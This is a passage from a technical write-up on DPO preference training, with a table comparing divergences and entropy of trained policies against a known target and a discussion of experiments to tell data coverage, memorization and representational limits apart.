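| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 5.08 |
| Exact fit to the target | 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted policy, DPO on reference pairs | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.0006 | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
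| One logit per response, DPO on A–B pairs only | 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

Entropy falls in all three trained policies. With an exact fit, both divergences fall to zero. The divergences alone can't separate the cases in the last two rows. In both, the reverse KL falls sharply while the forward KL rises, which looks like mode-seeking, but the policy in the last row could represent the target perfectly and failed because the data never included C.

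The experiment would therefore also need to vary the data. If adding the missing comparisons lowers the forward KL, coverage was the problem. If collecting many labels per pair lowers it, the model had memorized individual judgments. A gap that persists with plentiful data and long training suggests that the network cannot represent the target. Two further runs could test this, one training the same network by maximum likelihood on samples from the target and the other minimizing the reverse KL directly. If both reach the target, the network can represent it, and DPO's failure must come from its loss or its optimization. Tracking the probability of low-reward responses would help detect the squeezing effect, which can raise the probability of a low-reward response simply because it is already likely.

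Several published experiments come close to testing DPO on a known target with separate good regions, using a policy that shares parameters between responses. GX-Chen and colleagues trained 100-token policies towards an exactly known target with two separate good regions, but used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Tajwar and colleagues' bandit problem with one-token responses also has a target that is easy to compute exactly, but it has only one good region. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO towards a known target in an experiment with 1,000 equally good responses, though their policy shared no parameters between responses.

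For a real language model, the closest thing to a measurement of these divergences is Ji and colleagues' density plot, which compares DPO with the optimal policy on samples from the reference policy. Their sentiment task has a known reward, so adding samples from the trained policy and the optimal policy would make it possible to estimate both the forward and reverse KL divergences.
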